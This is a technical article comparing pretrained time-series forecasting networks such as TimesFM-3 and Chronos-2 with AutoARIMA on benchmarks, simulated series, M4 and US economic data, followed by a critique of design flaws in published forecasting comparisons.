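The global models that won M4 and M5 were trained on the collections they had to forecast. The developers of a pretrained forecaster instead train one large network on an enormous mixture of other series and freeze its weights, so a user can supply the history of a new series and get a forecast without fitting anything. On the main public benchmarks, these networks now beat AutoARIMA by a wide margin. On monthly series with several years of history, the gap is much smaller, and on some tests AutoARIMA is ahead.

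### From a history to a forecast

Google released TimesFM-3, one of the strongest of these networks, on 31 August 2026. It has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion values from public datasets, Wikipedia page views, Google Trends and synthetic series. It can forecast the fan sales from the 120 monthly values alone.

Series come in very different units, so the software first rescales each one. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, write the usual operation as

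$$z(t) = \frac{y(t)-a}{b},$$

where a is typically the mean of the history and b its standard deviation. If fan sales average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a month with 130 sales becomes 1.5. A network output of 1.2 later becomes a forecast of 124.

TimesFM-3 then cuts the scaled history into blocks of 32 consecutive values, called patches, and converts each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. The 120 months make four patches, the first with eight empty places that the network ignores. A patch covers two years and eight months, so it contains the yearly pattern. The user doesn't supply s, so the network can infer the cycle only from the values.

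Twenty layers of calculation follow. An attention layer scores how relevant each earlier patch is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from the patches in those proportions. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which are proportional to e², e and 1. An autoregression also weights past values, but its coefficients stay the same throughout the series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains that attention weights depend on the history, so one frozen network can weight the past of two series differently.

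TimesFM-3 forecasts the whole horizon in a single pass, in blocks of 64 steps. For each step, it gives nine quantiles, from 10% (the value the outcome should fall below 10% of the time) to 90%. The median is the point forecast, and the 10% and 90% quantiles form an 80% prediction interval.

Developers train the network to produce quantiles with a lopsided penalty, the quantile loss. For a quantile level τ, an outcome y and a forecast ŷ, it is

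$$\tau\,(y-\hat y)\ \text{ if } y\ge\hat y, \qquad (1-\tau)\,(\hat y-y)\ \text{ if } y<\hat y.$$

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 9 for a forecast 10 units too low and 1 for a forecast 10 units too high. Raising the forecast by one unit reduces the loss by 0.9 when the outcome lies above it and increases the loss by 0.1 when the outcome lies below. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the outcome lies below the forecast 90% of the time, which makes the forecast the 90% quantile.

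| | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 | TiRex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 330 million | 120 million | 35 million |
| Links patches over time by | Attention | Attention | A recurrent network |
| Can use related series and covariates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantiles it produces | 10% to 90% | 21 levels, including 1% and 99% | 10% to 90% |

Small training choices, such as the scale on which the loss is computed, also affect accuracy. If developers compute the loss after undoing the scaling, a series with ten times the standard deviation has ten times the influence on the weights. TiRex's developers did this, while Chronos-2's computed the loss on scaled values. When Stepka and colleagues pretrained four network designs both ways, computing the loss on scaled values lowered MASE on the GIFT-Eval benchmark by 18.8% on average.

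### Where AutoARIMA stands on the public benchmarks

Forecasting researchers mostly rank pretrained models on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks built from 23 datasets, with observations from seconds to years apart. A method's overall score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of its quantile loss divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast. fev-bench has 100 tasks and reports a skill score, which is one minus a similar geometric mean, so a skill of 20% means 20% less loss than seasonal naive.

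*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), which presents another pretrained model, lists the scores of the leading networks in September 2026. Chen and Wang give AutoARIMA's GIFT-Eval score as of 14 July 2026, and *fev-bench* (2025) gives AutoARIMA's skill score.

| Method | GIFT-Eval loss (lower is better) | fev-bench skill (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.456 | 48.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 | 47.3% |
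| TiRex | 0.489 | 42.6% |
| AutoARIMA | 0.912 | 21.3% |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 0% |

TimesFM-3's loss is half of AutoARIMA's on GIFT-Eval and about 35% lower on fev-bench. AutoARIMA is only 9% better than seasonal naive on GIFT-Eval. It also trails older neural networks trained separately on each dataset, such as N-BEATS (0.816).

Statistical methods no longer appear near the top of either leaderboard. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that pretrained models held the first six places among 29 methods on fev-bench in September. TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tabular data with no special training on time series, placed sixth. The *Chronos-2* (2025) paper ranked its model ahead of every existing pretrained model on fev-bench in October 2025, but TimesFM-3 has since passed it.

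*TW3Cast* (2026) reported that GIFT-Eval had 129 complete entries on 14 September. Many entries now combine or fine-tune pretrained models. *STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reported that an ensemble ranked first with a loss of 0.423.

Failed runs worsen AutoARIMA's scores somewhat. When a statistical method exceeded the time limit on a GIFT-Eval task, the benchmark substituted the seasonal naive result, which has a ratio of 1. If this had happened on half of the 97 tasks, AutoARIMA's geometric mean on the other half would be 0.912², or 0.83, which is still far behind the pretrained forecasters. On fev-bench, AutoARIMA timed out on only four tasks.

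Covariates don't explain the gap either. On fev-bench, 42 tasks include covariates such as prices or weather, but TiRex can't use them and still has twice AutoARIMA's skill.

The choice of data probably matters more. Most fev-bench tasks use weekly or more frequent observations, and GIFT-Eval has only one quarterly and one yearly task. Frequent data often have several seasonal cycles or one very long one, and seasonal ARIMA handles both badly. In Ahamed and colleagues' own comparison, Chronos-2 had a lower MASE than ARIMA on all ten datasets. The gap was only 2% on daily solar power (0.685 against 0.699), but ARIMA's error was about four times Chronos-2's on road traffic and New York taxi rides, which is consistent with ARIMA lacking the right seasonal period.

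### Did the networks train on the test data?

A network that trained on the held-out values can score well without forecasting well. Marcel Meyer and co-authors (not the Meyer of *t0*) examined this contamination in *Rethinking evaluation in the era of time series foundation models* (2025). According to Ebrahim and colleagues, the paper covered 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models, and only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

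The 6% figure makes contamination look worse than it is for any single model, because one network out of 22 is enough to remove a dataset from the clean list. But contamination can also be indirect. A network trained on web searches from 2020 could use information about the pandemic to "forecast" air travel from a cut-off in January 2020, even if its training data included no air-travel series. AutoARIMA doesn't have this advantage because it estimates its coefficients from one series' history up to the cut-off.

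Both benchmarks try to limit the leakage of test data into pretraining. GIFT-Eval keeps its test datasets out of the pretraining collection it offers to developers. Chen and Wang found that all three pretrained models they compared are marked as leakage-free in their submission records, but these are the developers' own statements. If a model's developers declare that they trained on a task's dataset, fev-bench replaces the model's score on that task with that of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. For the smaller *t0* model, this affected eight tasks and lowered its skill from 42.9% to 42.2%.

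Contamination probably explains only a small part of the lead on the leaderboards. The newer TIME benchmark consists of 50 datasets assembled to lie outside public training collections. TimesFM-3's loss is 46% below that of seasonal naive on TIME, compared with 54% on GIFT-Eval. Most of the advantage therefore remains, although the eight-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of contamination because the two benchmarks use different datasets.

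### A test on 7,200 simulated series

Ebrahim and colleagues ruled out memorized test series by generating new ones in September 2026. They simulated 200 series from each of nine processes at each of four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations). The methods forecast the next 12 values of all 7,200 series. They wrote down the design, the statistical tests and five predictions before producing any forecasts.

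The table shows the average MASE with 96 observations. The MASE scale depends on the process, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Process | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, φ = 0.7 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Mixed model, φ = 0.6 and θ = 0.4 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 3.94 | 4.02 |
| Seasonal ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)12 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and yearly seasonality | 0.73 | 0.76 |
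| Slowly wandering level with one sudden jump | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| S-shaped growth that levels off | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| Intermittent demand, with sales in 30% of periods | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Autoregression with changing volatility | 1.10 | 1.10 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and AutoARIMA had the lowest in 10. In the other 10, the lowest error came from seasonal naive, Theta, ETS or the average of Theta, ETS and AutoARIMA. In paired tests, TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than AutoARIMA in 11 combinations and significantly less accurate in 9. The difference was not significant in the other 16, but the tests could rarely detect gaps below about 6%.

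The other four methods did much worse, with 10 significant wins against TimesFM-3 and 102 losses. The average of the three statistical forecasts won only 3 comparisons and lost 27, although the researchers had predicted it would be the hardest to beat, as the competitions suggested. Including Theta hurt the average. Theta assumes a fixed seasonal pattern, and its error was more than four times AutoARIMA's on the seasonal ARIMA process with 200 observations.

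TimesFM-3's wins on intermittent demand, probably four of its 11, deserve little weight. As with M5's slow-selling products, forecasts close to zero do well on absolute error. Forecasting zero every period gave a MASE of 0.67 to 0.72, depending on the length of the history, while TimesFM-3's was 0.68 to 0.78. AutoARIMA beat TimesFM-3 at all four lengths on RMSSE, which favors forecasts of the average.

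The results on the plain autoregression are more surprising because AutoARIMA's search includes the exact model that generated the data. With 24 observations, AutoARIMA's MASE was 1.49 and TimesFM-3's was 1.42. AutoARIMA has to choose orders and estimate coefficients from those 24 values, whereas TimesFM-3's weights are already fixed. An ARIMA model with the true orders beat TimesFM-3 on this process, so order selection was the main reason AutoARIMA lost.

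### Two seasonal cycles or four

TimesFM-3's clearest advantage was that it avoided large errors. For each combination of process and length, the researchers divided each method's average MASE by the lowest average among the methods. TimesFM-3's highest ratio was 1.31, so its average error was never more than 31% above the best method's. AutoARIMA's highest ratio was 2.22, and the other statistical methods had even higher ones.

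Both of these worst cases come from the seasonal ARIMA process:

| Months of history | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.03 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| 48 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| 96 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 1.16 |

With 24 months of history, AutoARIMA chose a non-seasonal model for all 200 series, in both Python and R, because its code doesn't allow seasonal terms for so short a history. From 48 months on, it chose a seasonal model every time, and its error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. On the other seasonal process, which comes from the ETS family, its error was 4% to 12% lower.

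AutoARIMA's 21% to 24% lead is close to the largest it could achieve, because the data came from the family of models it searches and the researchers gave it the correct period of 12. TimesFM-3 received only the values. When the researchers added a yearly sine and cosine wave as covariates, its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal combinations, so the missing period doesn't seem to explain the gap. Giving AutoARIMA the period is reasonable, since an analyst normally knows that data are monthly.

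The 2.22 ratio is less robust because it depends on seasonal naive, which also received the period and was the best method with 24 months. Without seasonal naive, TimesFM-3 would have been the best method, and AutoARIMA's ratio would have fallen to 2.28 / 1.32 = 1.73.

Ebrahim and colleagues tested this directly in a version with random process parameters. The statistical methods used a period of 12 only if the M4 seasonality test detected one. The smallest worst ratio among these methods was 1.58, against 1.55 for TimesFM-3. With 24 months of data, AutoARIMA's forecasts were no better than before. The ratio fell because the seasonality test can't run on two cycles, so seasonal naive lost its period and its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26. The researchers introduced worst ratios after drawing up their plan, so this result is more exploratory than the paired tests.

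The main pattern held with random parameters and a known period. TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the best statistical method's stayed between 2.09 and 2.32, even with added outliers or more extreme shocks. Outliers reduced AutoARIMA's lead on the seasonal ARIMA process and eliminated it at one of the three longer history lengths.

The pretrained forecasters TiRex and Chronos-2 were less reliable than TimesFM-3. In the main design, their worst ratios were 2.24 and 2.75, neither better than AutoARIMA's. Chronos-2 won 10 significant comparisons with AutoARIMA and lost 10, while TiRex won 9 and lost 12.

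### Forecasting four years ahead

The researchers later simulated the nine processes again with a 48-step horizon. The table gives the worst ratios for each part of the horizon, leaving out the S-shaped growth process.

| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

AutoARIMA had the smaller worst case beyond two years of monthly data. TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the typical combination, with a median ratio of 1.06 against 1.09 for AutoARIMA.

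Excluding the growth-process series improves TimesFM-3's results. With 200 observations, those series had leveled off near a value of 200 before the forecast began, and they stayed there. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48, and Chronos-2's to 146. Over the whole horizon, the MASE was 8.4 for TimesFM-3, 2.5 for AutoARIMA and 1.1 for seasonal naive. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish why the networks forecast a decline, and they advise checking long-range forecasts against the recent level of the series.

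### M4 and the economy of 2025–2026

Simulated series are cleaner than real ones, so the study also used 1,000 monthly M4 series with at least 120 months of history. The table shows the OWA on the competition's 18-month test period, and the MASE with the history cut to its last 24 or 48 months.

| Method | MASE, last 24 months | MASE, last 48 months | MASE, full history | OWA, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
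| M4 runner-up (learned weights) | – | – | 0.889 | 0.831 |
| M4 winner (Smyl) | – | – | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and AutoARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 | 0.868 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 | 0.891 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.161 |

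With the full history, TimesFM-3's OWA was 3% lower than AutoARIMA's and its MASE was 1% lower. A larger test with up to three cut-off dates per series found no significant difference between the two (MASE 0.914 against 0.923). With 48 or more months of history, the average of the three statistical forecasts was as accurate as TimesFM-3. The M4 competition's runner-up, the most accurate entry on this sample, beat every pretrained model.

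AutoARIMA needs more data to do well here too. Its error was 12% higher than TimesFM-3's with 24 months of history and 6% higher with 48. But its failure with only two seasonal cycles was much milder than in the simulation. Even without any seasonal terms, it beat seasonal naive by 10%, since many M4 series have a strong trend and only modest seasonality.

The networks may have had an advantage on M4. The original Chronos models were trained on its monthly series, excluding the last 18 months, and TimesFM-3's synthetic training data are undocumented.

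The researchers ran a cleaner test on 101 monthly US economic series. Each method forecast January 2025 to June 2026 from the previous 20 years of data. The documented training data for TimesFM-3 end in November 2023, before the forecast period.

| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and AutoARIMA | 0.556 | 0.445 |
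| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 |

AutoARIMA had the lowest mean error, 11% below TimesFM-3's, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series account for much of the gap, including short-term interest rates, where TimesFM-3 projected the 2024 cuts to continue much further than they did. The test also used a single cut-off date, and economic series move together, so the 101 series provide much less independent evidence than 101 unrelated series would. Still, the results show that a large lead on GIFT-Eval need not carry over to monthly economic data.

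### Are the prediction intervals reliable?

An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The table shows how often it did in the three tests.

| Test | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 | TiRex | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated series, 12 steps | 81% | 79% | 84% | 79% |
| M4 monthly, 18 months | 76% | 78% | 80% | 78% |
| US economic series, 18 months | 84% | 80% | 86% | 91% |

These averages make all four methods look better calibrated than they are, because intervals that are too wide on one process can offset intervals that are too narrow on another. TimesFM-3's coverage ranged from 58% to 92% across the 36 simulated combinations. Its average distance from 80% was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for AutoARIMA.

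The largest difference appeared after a sudden jump in level. An ARIMA model treats the jump as an ordinary error, which raises its estimate of the error variance and widens every later interval. AutoARIMA's 80% intervals contained 99% of the outcomes on this process. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide as the statistical methods' and contained 83% to 89% of the outcomes.

Both methods' prediction intervals became too narrow at longer horizons. In the 48-step simulation, coverage at steps 25 to 48 was 76% for TimesFM-3 and 72% for AutoARIMA.

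AutoARIMA has the practical advantage that it can produce an interval at any level. A shop that wants to run out of fans only one month in a hundred needs the 99% quantile, but the highest quantile TimesFM-3 produces is 90%. TiRex's software returns the 10% quantile when a user asks for the 1% quantile. On a subset of GIFT-Eval, Meyer and colleagues found that 9.9% of outcomes fell below the value TiRex returned. Chronos-2 learns the extreme quantiles directly, and 0.9% of outcomes fell below its 1% quantile. But its 80% intervals on the same data were too narrow, containing only 74% of outcomes.

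### How much history does ARIMA need to catch up?

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) looked for the break-even point, the smallest training set with which a conventional method matches the best pretrained one. They used 30 datasets and trained seasonal naive, ETS, AutoARIMA and boosted trees on six portions of the data, from the latest 2% to all of it. Their pretrained models were Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama, which are older than TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2.

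The pretrained models were ahead at every training size on 16 datasets. A conventional method caught up on six others using at most 5% of the data, and on another eight using 20% to 100%. AutoARIMA was the best conventional method on 11 datasets, more than any other.

To save computing time, Jerome and Simon fitted AutoARIMA to at most the latest 200 values and capped the seasonal period s at 24, which limits it severely on long series. In data recorded every 15 minutes, a day has 96 observations, so s = 24 describes a six-hour cycle. In datasets with more than 10,000 training values, even the smallest training portion contains at least 200, so AutoARIMA received the same 200 values at every training size and could not improve with more data. This happened in eight of the 16 datasets on which no conventional method caught up.

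The same cap affects the study's influenza data, a weekly series of reported illness. Chronos-Bolt had a MASE of 1.77, against 2.76 for ETS, the best conventional method. But the flu season returns every 52 weeks, and both ETS and AutoARIMA had to use a period of 24, so the result is weak evidence of how a properly specified seasonal ARIMA would forecast influenza.

The cap on s doesn't affect monthly data, where the results are reversed. The table shows the MASE with all the training data.

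| Monthly dataset | Training months | Best pretrained model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 46 | 0.357 | 0.351 (AutoARIMA) |
| M3 | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 (AutoARIMA) |
| Hospital | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 (ETS) |
| Tourism | 145 | 1.364 | 1.108 (seasonal naive) |
| US economy | 436 | 0.638 | 0.594 (ETS) |

A conventional method won on all five collections. This is weak evidence, because the researchers reduced each collection to one series by averaging up to 100 of its members, so the table covers only five series. They also picked the best method on each side by its test score, which a forecaster can't do in advance.

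Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained model when a seasonal series has fewer than 700 training values. Ten datasets met these conditions, and on five of them conventional methods overtook the pretrained models as the history grew. On six of the ten, the recommendation held with less than 20% of the history only because the series was then too short for the study to run any conventional method.

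Further training on the user's own data rarely helped. A light form, which adjusts a small number of added weights, reduced the error by more than 5% on 3 datasets and increased it by more than 5% on 11.

### What the forecasts cost

Jerome and Simon list the need for a graphics processor as one of the main drawbacks of a pretrained model. In their own experiments, though, the pretrained models took only about four hours on one graphics card, including all the extra training, while the conventional methods took about an hour on an ordinary processor.

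Once training is over, AutoARIMA can be the slower method. Ebrahim and colleagues timed the methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 months:

| Method | Hardware | Milliseconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | One processor core | 3 |
| Theta | One processor core | 9 |
| ETS | One processor core | 107 |
| AutoARIMA | One processor core | 2,370 |
| TimesFM-3 | Ordinary processor, 12 threads | 47 |
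| TimesFM-3 | Consumer graphics card | 25 |

At these speeds, 100,000 such series would take TimesFM-3 about 40 minutes on the graphics card and AutoARIMA 66 hours on one core, or three hours on 22 cores. TimesFM-3 can run without a graphics card, but it uses about 1.3 gigabytes of memory however few series there are. For a few dozen series, the difference in running time hardly matters.

TimesFM-3's license may matter more than speed, because Google allows only non-commercial use of the weights and a business would need a separate agreement. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 have licenses that permit commercial use, but neither kept its worst ratio as low as TimesFM-3 did in the simulations. TimesFM-2.5's worst ratio was 2.18 and Chronos-2's was 2.75, compared with 2.22 for AutoARIMA.

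## Why do published comparisons disagree, and what makes one fair?

Published studies report that machine-learning models have errors 2% to 87% lower than ARIMA's. On the monthly collections described so far, the gap is usually a few percent, and either method can be more accurate. Differences in the data explain part of the spread in reported results, but many studies also contain design faults that favor one method. Hewamalage and colleagues list these faults and report finding some of them in papers that won awards at leading AI venues.

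### Weak ARIMA baselines

Tripathy, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum machine learning geospatial time-series by seasonal encoding*, forecast rainfall one month ahead in Napak, a drought-prone part of Uganda where rainfall has a clear yearly cycle. Their model is designed for a quantum computer, but they simulated it on ordinary hardware. They compared it with an ARIMA(7,0,6) model, which they chose from 182 combinations of p, d and q, none with seasonal terms.

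A non-seasonal model can still reproduce a yearly cycle. For example, w(t) = 1.73w(t−1) − w(t−2) repeats every 12 months, because 1.73 is twice the cosine of 30 degrees, a twelfth of a circle. But the chosen model needed 13 coefficients to do what a seasonal difference and two or three coefficients usually do. Its root mean squared error (RMSE) was 55.5 mm, against 52.8 mm for the best quantum model. A seasonal ARIMA model could plausibly have closed this 5% gap. The study also left out the simplest benchmark, the average rainfall of each calendar month.

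Long seasonal periods can make automatic order selection too slow. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, forecast hourly electricity demand a day ahead for 37 US utilities. They tried AutoARIMA but found it too slow, so they set the orders by hand to (1,0,1)(1,0,1)24 for every utility. With s = 24, the model has no weekly cycle. The boosted trees and the nearest-neighbour method also received temperature forecasts, which the description of the ARIMA model does not mention.

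| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Triebe and colleagues' own model | 0.58 |
| Boosted trees | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.61 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 0.77 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.00 |

The seasonal naive forecast was also handicapped. The forecasters worked at 2 pm, when that day's data were incomplete, so they repeated the demand from 48 hours before each target hour. Monday's forecast was Saturday's demand, and on four days of the week the method used weekend demand to forecast a weekday, or the reverse. Repeating the same hour of the previous week would have avoided this. Adding Fourier terms for the day and the week to ARIMA, with temperature as a regressor, would have allowed a fast non-seasonal search.

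An ARIMA model labelled "auto" may come from a limited or flawed search. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (Shapiro and Panvelwala, 2026) compares Meta's forecasting program Prophet with several ARIMA models on Tesla's share price and on daily retail sales. Its automatic search allowed p, d and q up to 2 and no seasonal terms, although the sales have a strong weekly pattern. The search also compared AIC values between models with different d, which is invalid. The paper does include a seasonal model for the sales data, with orders set by hand.

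### The claim of an 87% improvement

*Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series* (Siami Namin and Siami Namin, 2018) compared ARIMA with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that learns which earlier information to keep. It reported that the LSTM's average error was 87% lower than ARIMA's on six stock-market series and 84% lower on six economic ones. Other authors have cited this much-quoted result as evidence that deep learning has overtaken ARIMA.

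The study used ARIMA(5,1,0) for every series without searching for a better order. That is poor practice, but it can't explain an 87% gap. The S&P 500 series had 568 months of training data, so even five useless coefficients would add only about 1% to the error variance.

The test procedure is a more likely cause. Both methods forecast one month at a time over the last 30% of each series. In the printed algorithm, the LSTM receives test value *i* as input, and the program then scores its forecast against the same value. If the program ran as printed, the network would receive each value before forecasting it. According to the paper, the listing omits some steps, including data transformations, so the real program may have shifted the inputs by a month.

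The scores suggest an error. The S&P 500 averaged roughly 1,450 points over the two decades to 2018, and its monthly changes had a standard deviation of about 4%, or 58 points. ARIMA's RMSE was 55.3, about what a forecast of no change would score. The LSTM's was 7.8, which would mean predicting the index a month ahead to within about half a percent, and nobody can do that. A naive benchmark would have made the problem obvious, because the LSTM would have beaten it by a factor of seven on a series that is close to a random walk.

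The averages are also misleading, because the authors averaged errors in different units:

| Economic series | ARIMA | LSTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care prices | 0.810 | 0.801 | 1% |
| Food and beverage prices | 0.478 | 0.397 | 17% |
| Housing prices | 0.522 | 0.430 | 18% |
| Transportation prices | 2.672 | 0.569 | 79% |
| Dollar exchange rate | 1.286 | 0.251 | 80% |
| Money supply | 30.231 | 3.170 | 90% |
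| Average | 5.999 | 0.936 | 84% |

The money supply, measured in billions of dollars, accounts for 84% of ARIMA's total error, so it largely determines the average. The mean of the six reductions is 47%.

### What each method knows when it forecasts

Suppose a researcher tests two methods on the last 12 months of a series. If one forecasts each month using data through the previous month, and the other forecasts all 12 months at once, the first has a much easier task.

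For a random walk, the size of this advantage follows from a short calculation. The best forecast at any horizon is the last observed value. Let each monthly change have variance σ². The value *h* months ahead differs from the last observed value by *h* independent changes, so the error variance is *h*σ². Averaged over 12 months, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{(1+2+\dots+12)\,\sigma^2}{12} = \frac{78}{12}\,\sigma^2 = 6.5\,\sigma^2.$$

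With monthly updates, every error has variance σ². The same model's RMSE is therefore √6.5, or about 2.55, times as large without updates. A study that updated only its own method would report a 61% cut in error. With a 24-month test, the ratio would be about 3.5.

The advantage depends on how persistent the series is. The table gives the RMSE in units of σ, assuming the coefficients are known exactly.

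| Series | Updated every month | 12 months at once |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, φ = 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Autoregression, φ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| Random walk | 1.00 | 2.55 |
| Seasonal random walk, s = 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The seasonal random walk has no penalty because each forecast uses the value from a year earlier, which is already known for all 12 months.

This fault is easy to commit with machine learning because the inputs usually include last month's value. A researcher who builds the input table for the whole series and then splits it gives the model actual test values. Shapiro and Panvelwala avoided this by feeding their random forest its own earlier forecasts. Updating every month is just as fair if all methods do it and a forecaster would also have the new data in practice. Researchers usually re-estimate ARIMA at each step but retrain a network only occasionally, so a study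 should state how often it refits each model.

Plots can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Hewamalage and colleagues show that a naive forecast with regular updates looks excellent on a chart because it traces the actual series one step late. Without updates, the same method produces a flat line. Readers notice the short horizontal distance between the curves, but the forecast error is the vertical distance.

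Future values can also leak in through preprocessing. Suppose a model's input is a three-month centered average of the series, x(t) = [y(t−1) + y(t) + y(t+1)]/3. This input includes next month's value, which the model can recover exactly as 3x(t) − y(t) − y(t−1). Hewamalage and colleagues warn about smoothing, decomposing or normalizing the whole series before the split. They also describe a subtler case, a "one-day-ahead" model that uses the current day's average. That average isn't known until midnight, so the model can't run during office hours.

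### One short series

Many comparisons use a single series, often the airline passenger data. Shukla (2025), in *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP*, trained boosted trees and a seasonal ARIMA model on the data through 1958 and tested them on the 24 months of 1959 and 1960. The trees had an RMSE of 12.97, ARIMA 13.25 and ETS 11.90. The 2% difference between the trees and ARIMA was not statistically significant. The paper is mainly about explaining forecasts, and Shukla claims only a slight improvement.

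The numbers also can't be right for this series. ETS had a mean absolute percentage error of 5.10%, and every month in the test period had at least 342 thousand passengers, so the mean absolute error must be at least 5.10% of 342, or 17.4. But the mean absolute error can't exceed the RMSE, which Shukla gives as 11.90. The paper's summary table lists a maximum of 243 thousand passengers, while its text gives the correct 622 thousand. The scores would fit the table's values, so the study may have used another series by mistake.

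Even without such errors, a result on one series is weak evidence about other series. The airline data have an unusually regular pattern, and forecasters have known the 1959 and 1960 values for decades.

### Choosing settings on the test period

Tripathy and colleagues tried five ways of encoding the rainfall data at six circuit depths. They used separate validation months to decide when to stop training, but the 52.8 mm they compare with ARIMA is the lowest of the test scores. They chose ARIMA's orders using only the validation months.

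Each score is the average of five training runs with a standard deviation of 2.55 mm, so its standard error is about 1.1 mm. If all six depths were equally accurate and their scores independent, picking the best test score would give a result about 1.4 mm below their mean by chance, which is about half of the 2.7 mm lead over ARIMA. The LSTM benchmark, at 52.8 mm, had the same advantage, because its depth was also chosen by test score.

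The remedy is to choose the depth using the validation months and report the resulting test score, whatever it is. The 2018 study of ten learners and Jerome and Simon's break-even study made the same kind of choice using test data, which probably had little effect on their conclusions.

### Scores that reward different forecasts

The size of one model's advantage over another can depend heavily on the error measure. On the 37 utilities, the mean absolute error of Triebe and colleagues' model was 28% lower than that of boosted trees, but its MASE was only 2% lower. The utilities' average demand ranges from about 100 to 10,300 megawatt-hours per hour, so the largest ones dominate the mean absolute error, while MASE gives each utility roughly equal weight.

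The best-scoring forecast also depends on the error measure. The mean of the possible outcomes scores best on squared error, and the median scores best on absolute error. The mean and median differ for M5's slow-selling products, and also for an ARIMA model fitted to logarithms, because its forecast distribution is skewed on the original scale. Undoing the logarithm gives the median, which R returns unless the user asks for an adjustment. If the forecast errors in logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean is 4.6% higher. The unadjusted forecast does better on absolute error and the adjusted one on RMSE, although both come from the same fitted model.

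Training can create the same mismatch. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that score all methods on absolute error but train only the proposed method to minimize it, while the rivals minimize squared error. They also cite evidence that the mismatch matters less on large collections of series, where most measures agree on the best methods.

### Why AICc can't compare ARIMA with ETS or a network

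AICc looks like a way to avoid hold-out tests altogether, but it ranks only models of the same class. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*, a page from an online forecasting textbook, fits both kinds of model to 80 quarters of cement production, from 1988 to 2007:

| | ARIMA(1,0,1)(2,1,1)4 with drift | ETS |
|---|---|---|
| AICc | −107.3 | −0.6 |
| RMSE on the training data | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| RMSE on the next 25 quarters | 0.200 | 0.184 |

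The two models fit the past data almost equally well, and ETS forecast better, even though a 107-point AICc gap would normally be overwhelming evidence for ARIMA.

Most of the gap comes from how R calculates the two scores. Its ETS function leaves out constants that its ARIMA function includes. For 80 values, they add up to

$$80\times(1+\log 2\pi-\log 80) = -123.5.$$

Including them moves the ETS score to about −124 and puts ETS 17 points ahead. The comparison still isn't valid, because the ARIMA likelihood covers 76 seasonally differenced values, while the ETS likelihood covers all 80 original values and treats the starting level and seasonal pattern as coefficients to estimate.

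The AICc penalty also fails for neural networks. AICc uses the number of parameters to measure a model's flexibility, but a network whose training is stopped early is less flexible than its number of weights suggests. A pretrained forecaster has hundreds of millions of weights, none of them estimated from the series being forecast. Counting them all would make the correction term negative.

A rolling-origin test works for any method because it needs only forecasts in the original units. OTexts compares one-step forecasts of Australian air passenger numbers and gets a mean squared error of 7.86 for ETS and 9.62 for ARIMA. The R code reruns both automatic searches at every cut-off, so the test scores the whole procedure, including any mistakes in choosing the orders.

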